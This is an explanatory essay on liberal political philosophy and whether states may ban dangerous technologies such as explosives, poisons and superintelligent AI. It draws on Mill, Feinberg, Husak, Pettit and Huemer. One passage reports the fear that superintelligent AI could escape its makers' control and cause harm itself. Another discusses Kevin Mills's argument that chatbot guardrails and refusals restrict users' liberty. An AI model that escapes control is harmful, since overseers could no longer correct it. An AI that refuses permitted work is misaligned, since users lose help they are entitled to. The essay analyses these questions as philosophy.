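# Liberal objections to state bans on dangerous technologies, including AI

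## What a technology ban is and why liberals object to one

A technology ban is a law that forbids people to make, own, use or research something and punishes those who disobey. Liberal states forbid private citizens to own nuclear weapons and restrict work on dangerous pathogens. Some people now want a ban on building superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Liberalism, as philosophers use the word, is a family of political theories that treat individual liberty as the most important political value and assume that political authority needs a justification.

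Technology bans are in tension with liberalism. Hardly any liberal defends a private right to own a nuclear bomb. Yet a woman who kept one in her cellar, threatened nobody with it, and meant to leave it there until she died would have harmed no one. If the state imprisoned her, it would be punishing her for something that might have happened, and liberals ordinarily object to that. Perhaps liberal principles allow more punishment of harmless people than they seem to. Or perhaps liberals who accept the nuclear ban have made an exception, in which case they need to explain it, because whoever wants the next ban will ask for the same exception.

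### The presumption of liberty

Liberal arguments about bans begin with the burden of proof. The presumption of liberty is the view that people should stay free unless whoever would restrict their freedom can justify the restriction. *Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in Libertarianism.org's encyclopedia, places the burden on the challenger, usually the political authority, to show a sufficient reason against what a person wants to do. The person does not have to show that there is no such reason.

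Liberals who are not libertarians also hold this presumption in favour of liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) attributes it to John Locke and John Stuart Mill and, more recently, to Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls. Even so, according to the same entry, most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century supported regulations such as licences for professionals and health, safety and fire rules. The presumption matters most when the arguments don't settle the question. If nobody can say whether a new technology is dangerous, a legislature that applies the presumption strictly has to let people keep building it.

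### Kinds of restriction

A government that worries about explosives has several tools. It can ban their sale. It can license the sale, so that only people who pass a test or a background check can buy them. It can rely on liability, letting anyone buy them but making whoever causes damage pay for it. It can tax explosives to discourage people from buying them. Or it can fund only those mines and laboratories that follow its storage rules.

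People disagree about how far these differ from a ban. A licence requirement includes a ban, since it forbids the act to everyone without a permit. Liability applies later, through claims that private parties bring. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) classes criminal law as direct protection and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) as indirect protection, because tort law enables people to bring their own claims. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a tax whose sole purpose is to make a thing harder to obtain differs "only in degree" from prohibiting it, because it is a prohibition for those who cannot pay the higher price. He did not object in this way to taxes that a state levies because it needs the revenue.

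Funding conditions are a subtler case, and Pettit's distinction between penalties and offers helps with it. A penalty replaces the option of doing something with the option of doing it and being penalized. An offer that one can refuse keeps the original option and adds another. So a grant with conditions leaves a chemist as free as before, provided she really can refuse it. That seems doubtful where the state funds nearly all the work in a field.

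Bans also differ in how early they take effect. A law on explosives might punish only the person who sets off a charge in the street, or it might punish possession or manufacture. It might even forbid research into new explosive compounds, or publication of the findings. A ban on use punishes people only once they do harm, but it is little help against a weapon whose first use destroys a city. The earlier a ban applies, the more time the authorities have to act and the more people it catches who would never have hurt anybody.

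Bans do more harm when they cover dual-use technology or knowledge, which has both useful and harmful purposes. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is used in fertiliser and in explosives, and those explosives are used for quarrying as well as murder. A finished nuclear warhead has almost no civilian use, but the physics behind it has many. The earlier in a technology's development a ban applies, the more useful work it usually stops.

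### Four liberal views of coercion

Liberals agree that the state owes the woman with the bomb a justification, but four strands of liberal thought differ on what would count as one.

The most familiar liberal rule for when coercion is justified is Mill's harm principle, which allows it only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good may be a reason to argue with him, but it is not sufficient reason to compel him. Mill applied the principle to both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. He also insisted that harm alone does not justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination leaves the other candidates worse off, and society rightly does nothing about it. Mill wrote that "damage, or probability of damage" can justify interference, so the harm need not have happened yet. He thought that an official who sees someone evidently preparing a crime may step in before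 it is committed. The harm principle can therefore cover a bomb in a cellar. But Mill did not say how probable the damage must be, and if any probability were enough, the principle would protect very little.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick, the American philosopher who wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), understood rights as side constraints, or limits on what anyone, including the state, may do to a person even when doing it would make society better off overall. He argued from the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept pain today to avoid greater pain next year, because the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick held that this reasoning fails between different people, because no larger being suffers in one of its parts and gains in another, so sacrificing one person for others is simply using him.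 The entry objects that a utilitarian need not believe in any such being, and can hold that it is rational to reduce total harm, whoever suffers it. If Nozick is right, though, fewer expected deaths are not by themselves a reason to imprison the bomb's owner. The state must show that she has violated somebody's rights, so it matters a great deal whether merely exposing the neighbours to a risk violates theirs.

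Rawls and the philosopher Gerald Gaus held that a law must be justified to everyone who lives under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this requirement often rests on the idea that people are free and equal in that nobody is by nature subject to anybody else's authority. The encyclopedia's *Public Justification* states the requirement more generally. A coercive law is publicly justified if and only if each person who must live under it has sufficient reason to endorse it. On Gaus's view these reasons may differ, so a parent can endorse a ban on explosives for her children's safety and a pacifist can endorse it on religious grounds. Most writers in this tradition want reasons, or at least standards of judgment, that all can share. A person can't block a law through obstinacy alone, because these theorists ask what she would have reason to endorse if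 she were better informed and reasoned better. But if a well-informed engineer still judges the danger slight and has no sufficient reason to endorse the ban, it isn't justified to the public as a whole, and the presumption of liberty leaves everyone free. Rawls softened the requirement by applying it to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. Gaus wanted separate justifications for laws that do not interact strongly with one another, so a ban on a single technology would usually need its own justification.

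Republicans in the philosophical sense, which is unrelated to the American party, care about domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. Some of them regard their view as a rival to liberalism, but the two are hard to tell apart if liberalism is understood broadly. Isaiah Berlin, who defended liberty as the absence of interference, held that a person is free when all the doors before her are open. Pettit, the best-known republican today, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at his own discretion, since otherwise she chooses as she likes only because he lets her. The woman with the bomb seems to have this kind of power over her whole town, so republicans can object to the possession itself. However, Pettit considers a power less dominating when it is more difficult or dangerous to use, and setting off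 a bomb in her own cellar would be dangerous for her.

The same reasoning applies to the government that takes the bomb away. Pettit warns that any state strong enough to protect people from one another probably has the power to dominate them. His remedy is shared popular control of the state. His test is that people who dislike a law should have reason to think the decision went against them through tough luck, not because of a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. By that test, a strict ban with clear terms that people can contest in court may threaten freedom less than a mild one that an official applies as he pleases.

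### Six objections

Dynamite is a better example for explaining the liberal case against bans than the atomic bomb, because ordinary people have everyday uses for it. If, after a bombing, a government banned private individuals and firms from buying, making or keeping explosives, and banned anyone from publishing instructions for making them, liberals could raise six objections.

1. The harm is only possible. A man with a crate of dynamite in his barn has hurt nobody and very probably never will, so the law punishes him for a danger.
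2. Innocent users pay. Quarry owners and farmers with tree stumps to clear lose a useful tool on account of a few murderers, who may well disregard the law anyway.
3. Inquiry and speech suffer. A chemist can't test a more stable compound, and an engineer who has worked out why a charge went off early may not be able to publish her findings without breaking the law.
4. Citizens reasonably disagree about the danger. A farmer who has handled dynamite for thirty years and a commuter who survived the bombing can read the same figures and come to different conclusions, and the law makes the farmer live by the commuter's.
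5. Enforcement needs surveillance. Explosives are easy to hide, so police who take the ban seriously will want to track purchases, search barns and read the messages of people whom they have no particular reason to suspect.
6. The power will be abused or never given back. An official who may search for dynamite can search the house of a political opponent, and he may keep that authority long after the bombing has faded from memory.

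Mill thought the state's power to prevent crime was "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish it, because one can fairly describe almost any lawful activity as making some crime easier.

Liberals give these objections different weight. Followers of Nozick will stress that the man with the crate has violated no one's rights. Followers of Gaus will worry most about disagreement over the danger, and republicans about police discretion.

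These objections also conflict with one another. If the legislature exempts quarries, farms and anyone else with a legitimate use, someone has to find out who has one. For goods that lend themselves to crime, Mill suggested that sellers keep a register of each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. He thought this would hardly hinder honest buyers, and he may have been right, but they would all have to be registered to avoid the ban. Lifting the restriction on publishing creates a similar problem. The chemist has her journal again, but more people learn how to make explosives at home, and the police have more barns to search. A total ban avoids some of this surveillance, since any private stock of dynamite is illegal whatever its purpose, but it also stops every quarry in the country from using dynamite.

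## Identifying the liberty lost and the harm prevented

A ban on dynamite stops the quarry owner from blasting with it, the merchant from selling it and the hobbyist from setting it off for fun. Liberals do not regard these losses as equally serious, so they need to know which freedoms the ban restricts before they can judge whether the loss is too great. They also need to know exactly which harm the ban is meant to prevent, since almost any activity is dangerous to somebody.

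### The liberty lost

Rawls thought that some liberties, which he called basic, are so important that the state may restrict them only for the sake of liberty itself. His list in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure. He left out the right to own means of production, such as factories, and the freedom of contract that defenders of laissez-faire wanted. On this view, manufacturing dynamite is not a basic liberty, so a legislature may weigh a factory owner's interest in making it against public safety.

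Libertarians reject this ranking. They consider making, owning and trading things as basic as speaking or worshipping, so they demand as strong a justification for closing an explosives factory as for closing a newspaper. This view does not by itself imply a right to keep a nuclear bomb, because libertarian property rights are limited by other people's rights. In Nozick's example, the owner of a knife may leave it wherever he likes, but not in another person's chest. The disagreement is about whether merely endangering other people violates their rights.

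The dispute over Rawls's list matters less given the details of a typical ban. The dynamite law's clauses on publishing and research affect freedom of speech and perhaps freedom of thought, and its searches threaten the freedom from arbitrary seizure. Even a strict follower of Rawls must check a technology ban for clauses like these before treating it as a purely economic measure.

Mill objected to laws meant to make a commodity difficult or impossible to get because they infringe the buyer's liberty. His examples were the Maine Law (an American prohibition of alcohol), China's ban on importing opium, and restrictions on the sale of poisons. He did not base this objection on the seller's liberty, because he thought selling affects other people and so comes within society's jurisdiction. He supported free trade because it makes goods cheap and good, and he considered this argument separate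 from the principle of individual liberty.

Mill counts the liberty of buyers, so a ban that binds a few firms can restrict many people. By his reckoning, closing three dynamite factories restricts every farmer with a tree stump to remove. A ban on building superintelligent AI would directly bind the few companies able to attempt it, but Mill would count the liberty of everyone who might have used the system. A company's lost sales would not count as a separate loss of liberty. The distinction between maker and user works less well when they are the same person, as when a chemist mixes a new compound out of curiosity rather than to sell it.

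### Mill on poisons

Nineteenth-century households bought arsenic to kill rats, and a few people used it to murder relatives. Mill used the sale of poisons to examine how far the state may restrict liberty to prevent crimes and accidents.

Mill wrote that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, the state would be right to prohibit their manufacture and sale. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers falls on everybody else as well. His discussion suggests that he would allow a ban only on things with no innocent use, though he says just that a ban would be right in that case, not that it would be wrong in every other. For things that do have innocent uses, he looks for measures that hardly inconvenience honest buyers. He doesn't discuss a poison so destructive that no such measure would be enough.

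Mill accepted compulsory labels on poisons. The buyer can't wish not to know that what he has bought is poisonous, so a label doesn't infringe his liberty. Mill reasoned the same way about a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may turn him back by force without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too excited to think. Both examples concern danger to the person himself. A label doesn't stop a buyer who wants to poison someone else, and may even help him.

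Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison because he thought it would always make poison expensive for legitimate users and sometimes make it impossible to get. He preferred a register of buyers, and would also have let the law require a witness to the sale when the buyer had no prescription. He called such measures "preappointed evidence", a term he borrowed from Jeremy Bentham, and compared them to the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for contracts. These formalities let people make genuine contracts but make it hard to pass off fake ones. Similarly, a register lets anyone buy arsenic but makes it hard to poison somebody without being found out. Some proposals to register AI chips rest on the same idea. Registers deter people through fear of punishment, so they have little effect on a killer who expects to die or doesn't mind prison.

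The law could also restrict only people who have already proved dangerous. Mill held that the law should not ordinarily interfere with drunkenness, but that a man once convicted of violence while drunk could fairly be punished for getting drunk again. A dynamite law on this model would forbid sales to convicted bombers and allow sales to quarry owners, but it would not stop bombers without a criminal record from buying dynamite.

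Mill's preference for light restrictions fits his warning that governments abuse preventive power more easily than punitive power. The state usually has to show that someone committed a crime before punishing him, but it needs only a forecast to restrict him in advance, and he will find that forecast very hard to disprove.

### When a risk is enough to punish

Since Mill set no threshold of probability, later writers have tried to say when a risk justifies punishment. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), calls an offence consummate if the forbidden conduct always does harm, as murder and rape do, and nonconsummate if it sometimes does none. Attempted theft, drunk driving and possession of burglar's tools are nonconsummate, and so is nearly any offence of making or owning a banned technology.

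Nonconsummate offences, which a person can commit without harming anyone, are awkward for the harm principle. Joel Feinberg, its leading modern defender, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that a person is harmed only if someone wrongs her and sets back her interests. Read strictly, this would rule out every nonconsummate offence, including attempted murder, which Husak calls absurd. Liberals therefore let the state forbid conduct that risks harming others as well as conduct that does harm them. But Husak worries that this addition would let the state forbid almost anything. Pupils who drop out of school are arguably more likely to victimize other people than those who stay, yet hardly anyone thinks that the state may punish them for leaving. Requiring the risk to be unreasonable helps, because building bridges, practising medicine and driving all endanger people, but somebody must then decide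 which risks are unreasonable.

Feinberg offered rules for weighing the harm prevented against the liberty lost. The graver a possible harm, the less probable it must be before the state may forbid the conduct that threatens it, and the more probable the harm, the less grave it must be. A legislator must compare this risk, which combines gravity and probability, with the conduct's value to the person who engages in it and to others. The more valuable the conduct, the more risk it is reasonable to run. An ambulance driver, for example, may take a corner at a speed that would be criminal for a teenager showing off. These rules easily explain why liberals accept the ban on private nuclear weapons, since the harm would be enormous and a private bomb is worth very little to anyone. Dynamite is a harder case because the harm is smaller and it has many uses.

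Feinberg also thought that criminal prohibitions are legitimate only if they protect individual rights. Husak doubts that people have a right against every risk that the state may properly forbid. If a man keeps burglar's tools, it is hard to say whether he violates the rights of his neighbour, of everyone he might burgle, or of nobody. People can have a right only against unreasonable risks, and whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how its benefits compare with its drawbacks. Driving at 60 miles an hour might violate other motorists' rights this year but not next year if cars become safer. Philosophers usually expect rights to hold regardless of such calculations. Husak concludes that the state may sometimes punish a person for risking the violation of a right, even if she violated none.

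A follower of Nozick, who would punish only violations of rights, can't accept this without giving up much of his position. He could reply that some dangers are so great that imposing them is itself a violation. Husak comes close to agreeing in a footnote, where he suggests that illegally possessing radioactive materials is harmful whatever the owner does with them, but he doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the materials can leak and hurt the neighbours even if the owner never uses them.

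Feinberg's rules balance the interests of everyone affected, but they don't require that the person who goes to prison deserve it. To protect that person, Husak proposes four limits on laws against risk and, more tentatively, a fifth.

1. The state may forbid people to risk an outcome only if it could also forbid them to cause that outcome on purpose. Husak uses this against the argument that drugs make people lazy. The state may not punish deliberate laziness, so it may not punish people for taking something that might make them lazy.
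2. The offender must be highly culpable for the eventual harm. For attempts and conspiracies this generally means that she intended it. Husak leaves open whether knowledge or recklessness could ever suffice.
3. The conduct must really make the harm more likely. Common sense usually settles this for attempted murder, but for possession of some object the state needs evidence.
4. The conduct must not be too remote from the harm. A man who orders a disguise for a robbery has moved closer to committing one, but Husak thinks he has not yet done enough to deserve punishment.
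5. A person who abandons the dangerous course in time should go free. Someone who picks up an illegal weapon in order to hand it to the police is an example.

The rule about deliberately caused outcomes helps sort the arguments for banning AI. A ban meant to keep AI from making people idle would face Husak's objection to the drug laws. So would a ban meant to protect workers from fair competition, since deliberately winning their customers by doing better work is not a crime. Deliberate mass killing is a crime, so a ban meant to prevent mass killing satisfies the rule.

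The rules on culpability and causation are a bigger obstacle. A farmer who keeps two sticks of dynamite in a locked chest intends no harm and may not have made any harm more likely. Husak thinks such a person should be able to show in court that his act did not raise the risk. But if every farmer and quarry owner may do this, the total ban becomes a licensing system in which courts decide who may keep dynamite only after an arrest. A legislature that wants to protect harmless owners would do better to license them beforehand.

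Principles of this kind may not restrain anybody. In his later book *Overcriminalization*, Husak proposes more general limits on criminal law, including that the law must aim at a nontrivial harm or evil, that the conduct must be wrongful and that the offender must deserve punishment. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts these three limits but doubts that they would do much to restrain overzealous legislators. That worry seems fair for the rules on risk too, because a legislature determined to ban something can usually name a serious crime that the thing might help somebody commit.

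### Harm through somebody else's choice

When a merchant sells dynamite to a bomber, another adult has to decide to blow people up before the harm occurs, and the merchant may have no idea of the plan. Lawyers and philosophers call such harms remote. Most of the harm that people fear from ordinary dual-use technology is remote from the person who makes or sells it.

Liberals hesitate to punish people for what others may later choose to do. Husak applies a similar thought to a person's own later choices. Many people who get drunk in bars take a taxi home. A law against getting drunk in a bar would prevent some road accidents, but it would punish drinkers regardless of whether they would have taken precautions, and so treat them as less than responsible. The same reasoning seems to favour the dynamite merchant's customers, nearly all of whom would have used what they bought responsibly. Husak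 also considers someone who, like the merchant, sells a dangerous product. This person sells a gun for profit, knowing or ignoring the risk that the buyer will commit a crime with it. Husak thinks the sale might well be permissible, but admits ample room for doubt. The sale is clearly impermissible if the seller wants the crime to happen.

Duff and Marshall (2015) point out that writers on the harm principle often run two principles together. The first is that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The second is that it may regulate conduct only when that conduct causes or risks harm. Forbidding a careful quarry owner to use dynamite could meet the first condition but not the second. The ban may well prevent harm, because it is easier to keep dynamite from bombers in a country where nobody has any. Yet his own blasting hurts nobody and may not make a bombing any more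 likely. Mill appears to have wanted both conditions, since a few lines after stating the first, he added that the conduct the state wants to deter must itself be likely to produce evil to someone else. If he did, his principle protects the quarry owner better than its famous one-sentence version suggests.

Mill was less protective of people who profit from others' misconduct. He couldn't decide whether the state may punish the keeper of a gambling house but not the gamblers. He did think that sellers of alcohol have an interest in encouraging drunkenness, and that this justifies the state in restricting them and requiring guarantees. He would not have closed them down, because people who drink moderately also need somewhere to buy alcohol. A dynamite merchant who earns a commission on every crate has a similar incentive not to question buyers closely, so Mill's argument would support requiring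 him to do so.

There is also a practical case for waiting until somebody does wrong. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) describes restrictions on what AI systems can do and who may use them as often blunt, because they come so long before the misuse. Those who act later can take into account what a person has produced with the system and what they did with the output. This is partly why the police concentrate on finding and punishing crimes. But the paper notes many exceptions, such as controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, and holds that some misuses of AI will warrant early restrictions too.

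The exceptions make sense given what the authorities could still do after the first crime. If they catch a poisoner after one murder, they may save several other people. If somebody releases a nerve agent in a crowded station, most of the people the law was meant to protect may be dead before the investigation starts. When harm depends on a responsible adult's later choice, the state has a good reason to hold back from a ban while there is still time to influence that choice or limit the damage.

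Superintelligent AI might cause harm without anyone choosing to misuse it. Many who want to ban it fear that its makers would lose control of it and that the system itself would do the damage. In that case, the builder would cause the harm much more directly than a dynamite merchant whose customer misuses the dynamite, and couldn't blame a customer. The builder could still argue that the danger is small or that nobody knows how large it is.

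### Guardrails

Companies also restrict what people do with technology, and Kevin Mills, a philosopher at MIT, has applied a liberal argument much like John Stuart Mill's to these restrictions. He writes about guardrails, which are restrictions that developers build into products to prevent misuse. According to the Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*, an account of a talk he gave in December 2023, ChatGPT at that time would refuse to help build an explosive device or to write a story in which the covid vaccine caused major health problems. Mills argued that such refusals keep people from projects they ought to be free to pursue. He distinguished guardrails that a developer must impose from those it may impose but doesn't have to, and he wondered whether imposing one is ever truly praiseworthy.

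In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, Mills (2024) argues that developers should use guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse and, by proportionate means, to stop people from violating other people's rights. He rejects any broader authority as incompatible with respect for users' freedom. Some people will therefore misuse technology in ways that a stricter developer could have prevented, but he thinks we have excellent reasons to accept this as a consequence of liberty.

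The two purposes resemble Mill's cases of the unsafe bridge and the poisoner. A user doesn't want an accident, so preventing one takes little liberty from him, and a murderer has no claim to the means of murder. By this standard, refusing to help with a bomb is easy to defend, but refusing to write the vaccine story is much harder, because a misleading story doesn't obviously violate anybody's rights.

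*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) uses a common legal test to judge whether the limits that online platforms place on AI agents are proportionate. A restriction must be well suited to its aim, there must be no milder way to achieve that aim, and the costs must not outweigh the benefits. The test is partly meant to stop platforms from using security as a pretext for keeping out a competitor.

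A state ban is harsher than a company's guardrail, because a user who dislikes one company's restrictions can often switch to another without risking prison. A ban therefore arguably needs at least as good a reason as a guardrail, which would make Kevin Mills's two purposes a minimum standard for legislators. But a government, unlike a company, is elected, and voters can remove it if it restricts them too much.

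### Ten misusers among a million buyers

Suppose a million people buy a poison that is useful against rats. Ten use it for murder and the rest use it on rats. Each murderer kills one person if the poison is ordinary and 100,000 if it is catastrophic, but everything else is the same.

A perfectly effective ban on the ordinary poison would save ten lives and take the poison from almost 100,000 honest people for each life saved. If a legislator values a life at $10 million, a figure used for illustration, the ban is worth having only if the average honest buyer values the poison at less than about $100. A ban on the catastrophic poison would save a million lives, and honest buyers would have to value the poison at about $10 million each to outweigh that, which is more than anyone would value killing rats.

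Many liberals distrust such sums, and Husak condemns sacrificing individuals for a greater total good. An honest buyer is just as innocent as before, and the chance that any given buyer is a murderer is still one in 100,000. If liberals apply Husak's rule about culpability strictly, they can't punish the honest buyer for buying the catastrophic poison any more than for buying the ordinary one, although there is now on average one death for every sale. Under Feinberg's rules, however, the case for a ban is far stronger, because the harm is 100,000 times as grave and no less probable, while the use is no more valuable.

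This conflict is less severe if the law aims mainly at sellers. A merchant who knows these figures and goes on selling the catastrophic poison is at least reckless, so punishing him is easier to justify than punishing his customers. A customer who knows why the ban exists and still buys on the black market isn't wholly innocent either, because she helps sustain the murderers' supply. The state can also rely less on criminal law. Feinberg recommended an agency that grants, withholds and suspends licences for pollution, where a single discharge may do little harm but many together do a lot. Sales of poison are somewhat similar, since the danger only becomes clear when they are considered together.

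Some of Mill's conclusions hold for both poisons. The state may still require labels, although they don't deter murderers. It may also keep a register of buyers, but for the catastrophic poison a register is not enough. Suppose that it deters nine of ten would-be murderers. The police will have the tenth's name and address in either case, but the tenth will have killed one person with the ordinary poison or 100,000 with the catastrophic one.

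Mill's objection to requiring a certificate from every buyer no longer holds when the poison is catastrophic. If a certificate costs each buyer $200 and stops all ten murderers, the requirement costs $20 million for each life saved from the ordinary poison, so his objection is understandable there. For the catastrophic poison, it costs $200 for each life. The poison's innocent uses are also no longer enough to rule out a ban, though they remain a reason to try certificates first if those would stop all ten murderers. If one murderer in ten could forge a certificate, 100,000 people would still die, and it would be hard to justify those deaths by other buyers' need to kill rats.

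Kevin Mills's claim that misuse is worth tolerating is likewise plausible for the ordinary poison. But his own proportionality condition allows such severe restrictions on the catastrophic one that little remains of the tolerance he recommends.

Mill's concern for the buyer still applies. However dangerous the poison is, banning it deprives 999,990 people of something through no fault of their own, and the state owes them a justification and, if possible, another way to deal with rats. His warning about preventive power becomes more urgent. Officials looking for something that can kill 100,000 people will find it easy to defend searching every house, and they can claim the same danger for a poison that is actually ordinary. Unlike everyone in the example, a legislature facing a new technology may not know how many murderers there are or how many people each will kill.

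## Weighing a small or unknown chance of catastrophe

When a technology is new, a legislature lacks the figures that made the poison example easy. Feinberg told legislators to weigh the gravity and probability of a harm against the value of the conduct that risks it. Suppose a new machine might kill all 8 billion people. The average toll is 800 million deaths if the chance is one in ten, but only eight if it is one in a billion, which is fewer than mountaineering kills in a year. A legislator who can't tell which chance is closer to the truth can't use Feinberg's rules to decide. His principle that graver harms justify a ban at lower probabilities doesn't help either, because the probability required for the gravest harm imaginable might be almost zero.

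Feinberg knew that his rules left much undecided. *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) quotes him as leaving the comparison of interests to the legislator's "own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg admitted that the harm principle loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality" once such rules supplement it.

Harcourt thinks the harm principle no longer limits much. By 1999 more than 15% of Chicago had voted itself dry, and the mayor defended closing bars and liquor shops by citing home values and children, not the immorality of drinking. Harcourt argues that once both sides can name a harm, the principle can't help compare them. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) similarly argues that a requirement of harm to others can't separate the risks people may impose from those they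 may not. Legislators need some other method, and the usual one is to calculate expected value.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, had long thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he used expected value to make one. The title is partly a joke, since he was arguing for a very intrusive state, not for concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government.

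He began by estimating how many people have yet to live. If humanity lasts another million years with a population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, the number is about 100 trillion. One millionth of that is 100 million, so on this reckoning a decision that creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century is as bad as one that kills 100 million people, though most people would laugh at somebody who worried about so small a chance.

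Huemer then argued that free societies will face much larger risks than that. He thinks political freedom has been almost entirely good so far. Free societies have more crime, in his view, but a lone criminal could kill only a few people, or at worst a few thousand, and anyone who wanted to kill more needed a government. He expects technology to change this, because technological advances nearly always let people produce larger effects with less money, time and expertise, and remain open to misuse. Jet aircraft carry crowds across oceans cheaply, but the energy needed to do so also made the attacks of 11 September 2001 possible. A cheap device for genetic engineering might let an amateur design an unusually cute kitten, or a virus that spreads like covid and kills like AIDS. If these trends continue for long enough, he argues, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

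At that point, Huemer thinks humanity would be destroyed almost immediately. He assumes only that people vary, not that they are wicked. If one person in a billion wanted to end the world, eight people would want to. When readers suggested better moral education, he replied that evolution and culture already push people away from suicide and murder. Both are rare as a result, but not rare enough for humanity to survive if anyone could kill everyone.

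He considered three remedies:

1. The state could restrict only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked so far, he says, because there are few of them, nuclear weapons above all. It may fail when there are many, and nobody may foresee every way to destroy the species.
2. People could build defences, such as resistance to engineered viruses. Again they may not foresee every threat, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. When the Soviet Union considered a missile defence, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told its leaders that the United States would simply build more missiles, which cost less than the means of stopping them.
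3. Everyone, including government officials, could live under constant observation, so that others could step in as soon as somebody tried to destroy the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar proposal.

Huemer left a fourth place on the list empty and asked his readers to fill it.

The argument holds only if the dangerous technology becomes cheap before anyone can respond. One reader objected that a technology would probably cause some smaller disaster first, such as the collapse of the internet or the financial markets, and that people would then have better evidence for giving up some freedom. That seems right for many technologies, though perhaps not for a contagious virus. The argument for watching everybody also doesn't yet apply to a technology that only a large organization can build. The state can restrict the few organizations that can build it, which Huemer says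 has worked for nuclear weapons.

### How much depends on future people

If one counts only the 8 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That is still terrible, but Huemer's total is 12,500 times as large. At the $10 million per life used in the poison example, removing the risk would be worth $80 billion, or $10 for each person alive. By Huemer's count, it would be worth $125,000 per person. People might accept a minor rule about laboratory equipment for a benefit worth $10 each, but they might have to accept almost anything for one worth $125,000 each.

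Feinberg's version of the harm principle seems to require the smaller count. In *Harm to Self* he allowed that an injury in the womb can count as harm, but only if the child is later born and suffers from it. By the same reasoning, extinction doesn't harm the people it prevents from being born. A liberal may still think it an immense loss that they never live, but to justify coercion by that loss, he needs some ground other than harm to others.

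Economists often give the future less weight in another way, by discounting losses more the later they occur. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, repeats an example that uses a discount rate of 5% a year. At that rate, losing all the real estate in Denmark, then worth about $238 billion, 500 years from now would count as a loss of $6 today. Huemer's figures imply about 100 million new lives a year. Discounted at 5%, a million years of those lives count for about 2 billion lives today, a quarter of the number of people alive now. Many philosophers think it absurd to count a person for less because of when she is born, and the economist and philosopher John Broome rejects such discounting for climate change. Anyone who agrees with him can't use discounting to escape Huemer's conclusion.

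The assumption that humanity would last a million years is a weaker point in the calculation. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every century, it would last about 10,000 years on average. That is long enough for a trillion future lives, so the one-in-a-million risk would mean an expected loss of a million lives instead of 100 million. Huemer expects dangerous inventions to keep coming, so his premises support the larger figure only if the state's protection works and never lapses. One of his readers doubted that tyranny would delay extinction for long.

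The dispute about future people matters much less when the risk is large. A 10% chance of killing everyone now alive comes to 800 million expected deaths. Someone who believes superintelligent AI carries a risk that large can defend strict measures for the sake of the living alone, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million has to count future people as well.

### What such sums would permit

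A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, multiplied by 100 trillion lives, is 100 expected deaths. It is hard to name any activity that certainly carries a smaller risk. A boy who drops out of school might become the terrorist who ends the world, so the state could force him to stay. But being forced to stay might also lead him to become that terrorist. Nobody can estimate chances this small, so an official could justify almost any restriction by making up a number.

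One reply is to ignore risks below some threshold. People do this all the time, and could hardly cross a road otherwise. Huemer would answer that the species will die by ignoring dangers that don't look imminent. He has a point, because small risks add up. If the threshold were one in 100,000, a thousand inventions, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would all be legal, and their combined risk would be about one in a thousand. The state could apply the threshold to the total instead, but then whether an inventor may proceed would depend on how many others had gone before her.

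Liberals can also limit what the state may do to people for the sake of a greater total benefit, as followers of Nozick already do. But absolute rights, which no benefit can outweigh, are hard to apply when nobody is certain whether an act will violate them. Huemer argued in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that such theories risk becoming absurdly demanding, irrelevant or paradoxical. Consider an absolute right of innocent people not to go to prison. If the state may not take any chance of violating this right, it must close the courts, because every court makes mistakes. If the right applies only when the judge is sure that the defendant is innocent, it will almost never protect anyone. And if the state may run a risk of up to 5%, it may hold two trials that each carry a 4% risk, even though together they carry a nearly 8% risk of at least one wrongful conviction.

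So liberals probably have to treat rights as weighty but not absolute. They can still insist that more serious violations require stronger reasons. A modest risk might justify closing one laboratory without coming close to justifying a camera in every bedroom.

Respect for individuals can also count in favour of a ban, because a machine that might kill everyone endangers billions of people who never agreed to the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports two arguments of this kind. Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up harms and benefits without asking who they fall on and whether those people chose the risk. Simon Caney argues that, with climate change, the people taking the gamble get nearly all the benefits while others bear the danger. Caney's argument would also apply to the makers of a dangerous AI if they expected to grow rich from it.

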